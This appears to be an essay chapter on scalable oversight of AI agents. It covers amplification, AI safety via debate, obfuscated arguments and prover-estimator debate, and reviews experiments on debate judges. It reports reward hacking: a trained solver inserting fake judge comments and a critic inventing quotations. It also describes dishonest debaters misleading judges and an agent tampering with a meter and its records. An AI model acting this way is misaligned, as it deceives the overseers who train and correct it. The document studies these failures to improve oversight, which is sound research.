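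Christiano and colleagues would mainly reply that the subquestions only have to add to intuition, not replace it. A supervisor can ask one copy for its overall impression of the contract offer, then use other copies to check the price and the delivery date. This is a good answer to the claim that amplification can't work without a complete set of explicit reasons, but it doesn't show where the intuition comes from. A copy that has learned only from the supervisor's judgements won't know what a million customers' replies would have taught it, so the supervisor can still lack knowledge that the agent has.

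A developer could supply that experience by training one of the copies on the results of past offers. This would probably work for familiar kinds of offer, since models have learned to predict research results in a similar way. But the supervisor would then receive a forecast without reasons, and a dishonest offer may be very likely to win the order.

Recursive reward modelling lets people judge the result, so they don't need an explanation. This is a sensible way to train a drone, because anyone can watch a test flight. It helps less when the result takes ten years to appear or the agent could interfere with the evaluation, and those are the cases where developers would most want approval feedback.

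For the contract offer, a supervisor could combine the two kinds of judgement. The copy with experience would rank the drafts by how likely they are to win the order, and the other copies would reject any draft with an unlawful term or an impossible delivery date. Amplification suits these checks because most of the knowledge they need is in documents. The agent could still benefit from any fault the checks don't cover, and the experienced copy would tend to rank such a draft highly if the same fault had helped win orders before.

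## Can debate help a supervisor judge actions before their results are known?

The copies that checked the contract offer answered only the questions they were given, so they could miss a fault that no question covered. Debate rewards a second model for finding such faults.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other in a zero-sum game. Each model receives the same question and states an answer. The models then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The judge is the supervisor, and the verdict is the training signal. After training, developers can ask a model for its answer without holding a debate.

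The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model does best by telling the truth and pointing out its opponent's errors. The models may also agree, so neither has to defend an answer it believes is false.

### How one line of argument can settle a question

A novice can't tell whether a strange Go move is good, but two strong programs can play on from that move to the end of the game, and the novice can count the score. The move's value depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, and the novice sees only one. That one is good evidence because each program chose the best replies it could find, so a different choice by either program would probably have given that program a worse result.

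Irving and colleagues want arguments to work the same way. A model that spots several weak points in its opponent's case attacks the weakest, and the opponent has to defend it. The judge needs to understand only the small claim on which the dispute ends.

Their example is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose one model claims 173 and has to say how many are in each half of the range. At least one of the counts must be wrong, so the other model points to it, and the first model must split that half again. After ten splits, the models disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a range up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is far too large to count, 100 splits are enough.

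Irving and colleagues describe the power of this game with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Let H be a procedure the judge can carry out quickly. If one model makes a statement x and the other replies with y, the first model can win whenever

there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows in the same way, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

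The proof assumes that both models have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies H without error. In the counting game, the second model needs the correct number of primes for every range the first might mention. Real models have limited computing power, and real judges may cling to what they already believe. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether debate works with people.

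### Debating one action

For an agent that acts in the world, Irving and colleagues suggest holding one debate for each action. Suppose the sales agent wants to send its contract offer, which promises delivery by 1 March. One model, the defender, argues that the offer will benefit the company, and another, the critic, argues that it will do harm. The critic says that the factory is short of 40 parts. The defender replies that a supplier will deliver them on 12 February. The critic says that the supplier's confirmation gives the date as 12 March. The judge opens the confirmation, sees that the critic is right, and gives the offer a low score. The judge gives this score without waiting for results, so it is approval feedback, which MONA could use.

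Answering every question in the tree about this offer took 156 judgements. The debate takes four judgements, because it follows a single branch from the decision down to one fact.

Debate might also help when the agent knows something the supervisor doesn't. In the example of ten network settings that look alike, the agent knows which one lets in an attacker. A second copy of the agent knows it too, and would earn a reward for saying so. But it can convince the judge only by pointing to evidence that the judge understands.

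In the original debate game, Irving and colleagues let both models choose what to defend. Another version assigns one model to predict harm and the other to predict benefit. If the action is good, the model predicting harm can then win only by misleading the judge. However, assigning the roles ensures that one model always looks for faults.

Some predictions depend on facts that the judge can't check in advance. Irving and colleagues point out that models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. Debaters can settle an argument about a long simulation by repeatedly splitting it, but only if the simulation involves no chance. The delivery date was easy to debate because a document already contained the answer, but no document shows whether the customer will sign.

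### Flaws that neither model can find

The models' limited computing power turned out to be a serious problem. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in 2020 in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The experimenters changed the rules to counter several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the argument had continued and so couldn't adjust its answers to fit.

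They found no solution to *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a large number whose prime factors no one has found. An honest debater can use a quick mathematical test to show that the factors exist. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Splitting either range again leads to the same problem.

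Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worried more about the physics debates, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments could also depend on many steps. In two partly expanded honest arguments, each with about 30 claims, the largest disagreement over any final claim was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely, the chance that all are true is only 29%.

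Checking steps at random doesn't help much either. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees only correct steps, as they would in an honest argument.

A critic that has learned from thousands of failed projects may correctly expect a proposed plan to fail without knowing which step will cause the failure. The defender can justify every step the critic asks about. A judge who sides with the defender will approve a bad plan, but accepting every vague warning would let critics block good plans too. Barnes and Christiano think experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer they couldn't justify step by step to a layperson.

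They concluded that, in general, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. *Doubly-efficient* debate is designed for models with limited computing power, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that the model arguing for the correct answer can expect the higher reward in it. However, the models must write out the whole argument in a form people could check, so they lose the benefit of examining only one branch.

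### Putting a probability on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to keep that benefit without requiring the critic to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim. In the last round, a human judges whether the remaining claim is true.

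The prover's reward in each later round is proportional to

a × (z − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and z is 1 if the claim holds according to the new round and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a is 1 if the prover said p was too low, −1 if it said p was too high, and 0 if it accepted p. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9, the prover said that was too high, and the new estimates imply 0.6. The prover gains −1 × (0.6 − 0.9) = 0.3 on average, and the estimator loses the same amount. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator is caught.

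An obfuscated argument no longer wins. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains very little.

An honest prover also has to be able to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it can if it knows the answer to every smaller question and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with probability no greater than

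ρ × ε

and ρ must be small for the method to work efficiently. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion requires every one of 100 claims to be true, ρ is 100.

The estimator can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable, so the method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. In practice, it would favour actions supported by several independent reasons and reject a brilliant plan that fails if any one of its 100 steps fails. An agent learning from this method might still miss a move like AlphaGo's Move 37.

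Under the theorem, the estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover, but this holds only if each claim splits into a small, fixed number of parts. The bound contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which equals 32,768 for five parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also corrected an error in how an earlier version defined stability. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

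Their guarantee is also about agreement with human judgement on the smallest claims. If one of those claims is that the customer will sign, the judge can only guess, and the models learn to match that guess.

### Do debates lead judges to the truth?

Many experiments give the debaters information that the judge can't see. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a false one. They revealed one pixel at a time to a judge that never saw the rest of the image. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% when the programs chose the six. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The programs couldn't misreport a pixel, and the one arguing for a false digit had to name that digit in advance.

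Later researchers replaced images with texts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and others (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who couldn't read the source text, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. Kenton and others (2024) also tested debate with no information hidden from the judge, and it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from giving the judge facts rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

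An agent's supervisor can face both problems. If the supervisor hasn't read the supplier's confirmation, a critic can help by quoting it. But the supervisor needs better reasoning if they have read everything and still can't see why the plan will fail.

Many of these studies compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. In consultancy, people with mainstream views became less accurate when the model argued against what they already believed, with their accuracy falling from 65.5% to 52.6%.

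Carro and colleagues tested 507 people and several language models on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Neither copy had a text that was hidden from the judges. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

| Judge | What the judge saw | Right before | Right after |
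|---|---|---|---|
| **One person** | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **One person** | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Group of people, votes weighted by confidence** | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| **GPT-5.2** | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but the debate group started out worse than chance, so even answering by coin toss after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% would also be a poor basis for training an agent. More confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read the same kind of debate before a group discussion. In the combined group, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone.

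Among the models, the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, but the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Before the debate, most of the models knew the answer more often than people did, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests why results vary so much. In programming and logic tasks, debate improved on consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models that showed no benefit, the judge checked much less once it had a critic's statement to read, and treated the criticism as testimony rather than as claims to verify. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

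Weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had models work through their disagreement together. With one pair of models, this format did 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger groups of judges. Engels and colleagues also estimated that debate would do barely better than guessing when the debaters are far more capable than the judge.

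### Training with a critic

These experiments mostly used models that hadn't been trained to debate, so they provide little evidence about what happens when training rewards a model for convincing the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward. They trained one model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

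For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. In the comparison without debate, the judge saw only the solution. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
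|---|---|
| **The judge alone** | 72.6% |
| **The judge after reading a critique** | 74.7% |
| **The correct answer** | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The difference is only two percentage points, but the two methods diverged further as training continued. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

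The critic did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, and often complained about ambiguities in the problem instead. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues kept the game balanced by penalising critiques over a limit of up to 150 words. They think models will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this one. However, a short limit may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

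When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. In contrast, Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and others (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that accuracy rose but the debaters exploited the judge more.

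This is the best evidence here that debate can reduce single-step reward hacking, which MONA leaves in place. However, the solver was trained on one complete answer at a time, and the judge could in principle work out whether that answer was right. The claims that people judged and the programming and logic tasks also had known answers. No judge in these tests had to predict what an action would lead to. An invented reason why a customer will refuse an offer is much harder to disprove than an invented quotation from a solution, which the judge can easily check against the solution.

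### Would the judge do better to wait?

Ngo expected that seeing the later outcomes of proposed actions would help a judge a great deal. When two programs debate a Go move by playing to the end, the judge sees the outcome of a simulated game, but nobody can simulate a customer as exactly as a game of Go.

Scoring forecasts shows what the judge loses by not waiting. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest model says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the model that gave the higher probability to what actually happened wins, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. A better rule gives each model the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual result. The average scores are then

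honest: 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10

dishonest: 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18

The honest model scores better because the rule penalizes the dishonest one heavily when the rare failure happens. But the rule only works if someone can establish what happened. Before the result is known, the judge can only give an opinion, and a model that convinces the judge to be certain will score well for being overconfident.

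Ngo's objection is therefore strong when a decision depends on chance or on how people will react, but weaker when the decisive fact already exists, like the date in the supplier's confirmation. A judge who waited until March would learn that the parts were late, but a good critic could have shown that they would be before the agent made the promise.

Debate could also make it safer to wait for results before judging. In the machine example, a judge who sees a reading of 100 may reward the agent for tampering. A critic could point to the entry in the record that shows the agent opening the meter. But the agent would again have a reason to interfere with the evidence, including that record.

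Developers could instead train the debaters and the judge on past offers whose results they know and trust, then have them score new offers before the results are known. This would also show whether debate improves forecasts.

### The cost of debating every action

Debate is expensive if an agent takes many small actions. Language models process text in *tokens*, each about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a training run contains a trillion actions of ten tokens each, roughly the size of a single click, and the models spend 10,000 tokens debating each one. The ratio of debate to the agent's own output is

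10,000 / 10 = 1,000

| What the models debate | Number of debates | Agent's output, in tokens | Debate, in tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every action** | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 1,000 |
| **Every group of 100 actions** | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 100 trillion | 10 |

Even in the second row, there would be too many debates for people to judge them all. Each would be about 7,500 words long and take half an hour to read, so reading every debate would take five billion hours. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. The weak results for model judges make this proposal less reassuring than it seemed in 2018.

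Debating one action in 100, chosen at random, would also bring the ratio down to 10 while keeping each step small. The agent could learn from only those actions, or a model could predict the verdicts on the rest. Shorter debates would lower the ratio too, and one critique may provide most of the benefit. For agents much less capable than people, Shah thought an ordinary human supervisor, or perhaps a model, would be enough without debate.

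Grouping actions makes each step harder to judge. A hundred clicks might be enough to change a customer's record, write an offer and send it. If a debate about all hundred clicks is as long as a debate about one, the judge gets only 100 tokens of argument per click instead of 10,000.
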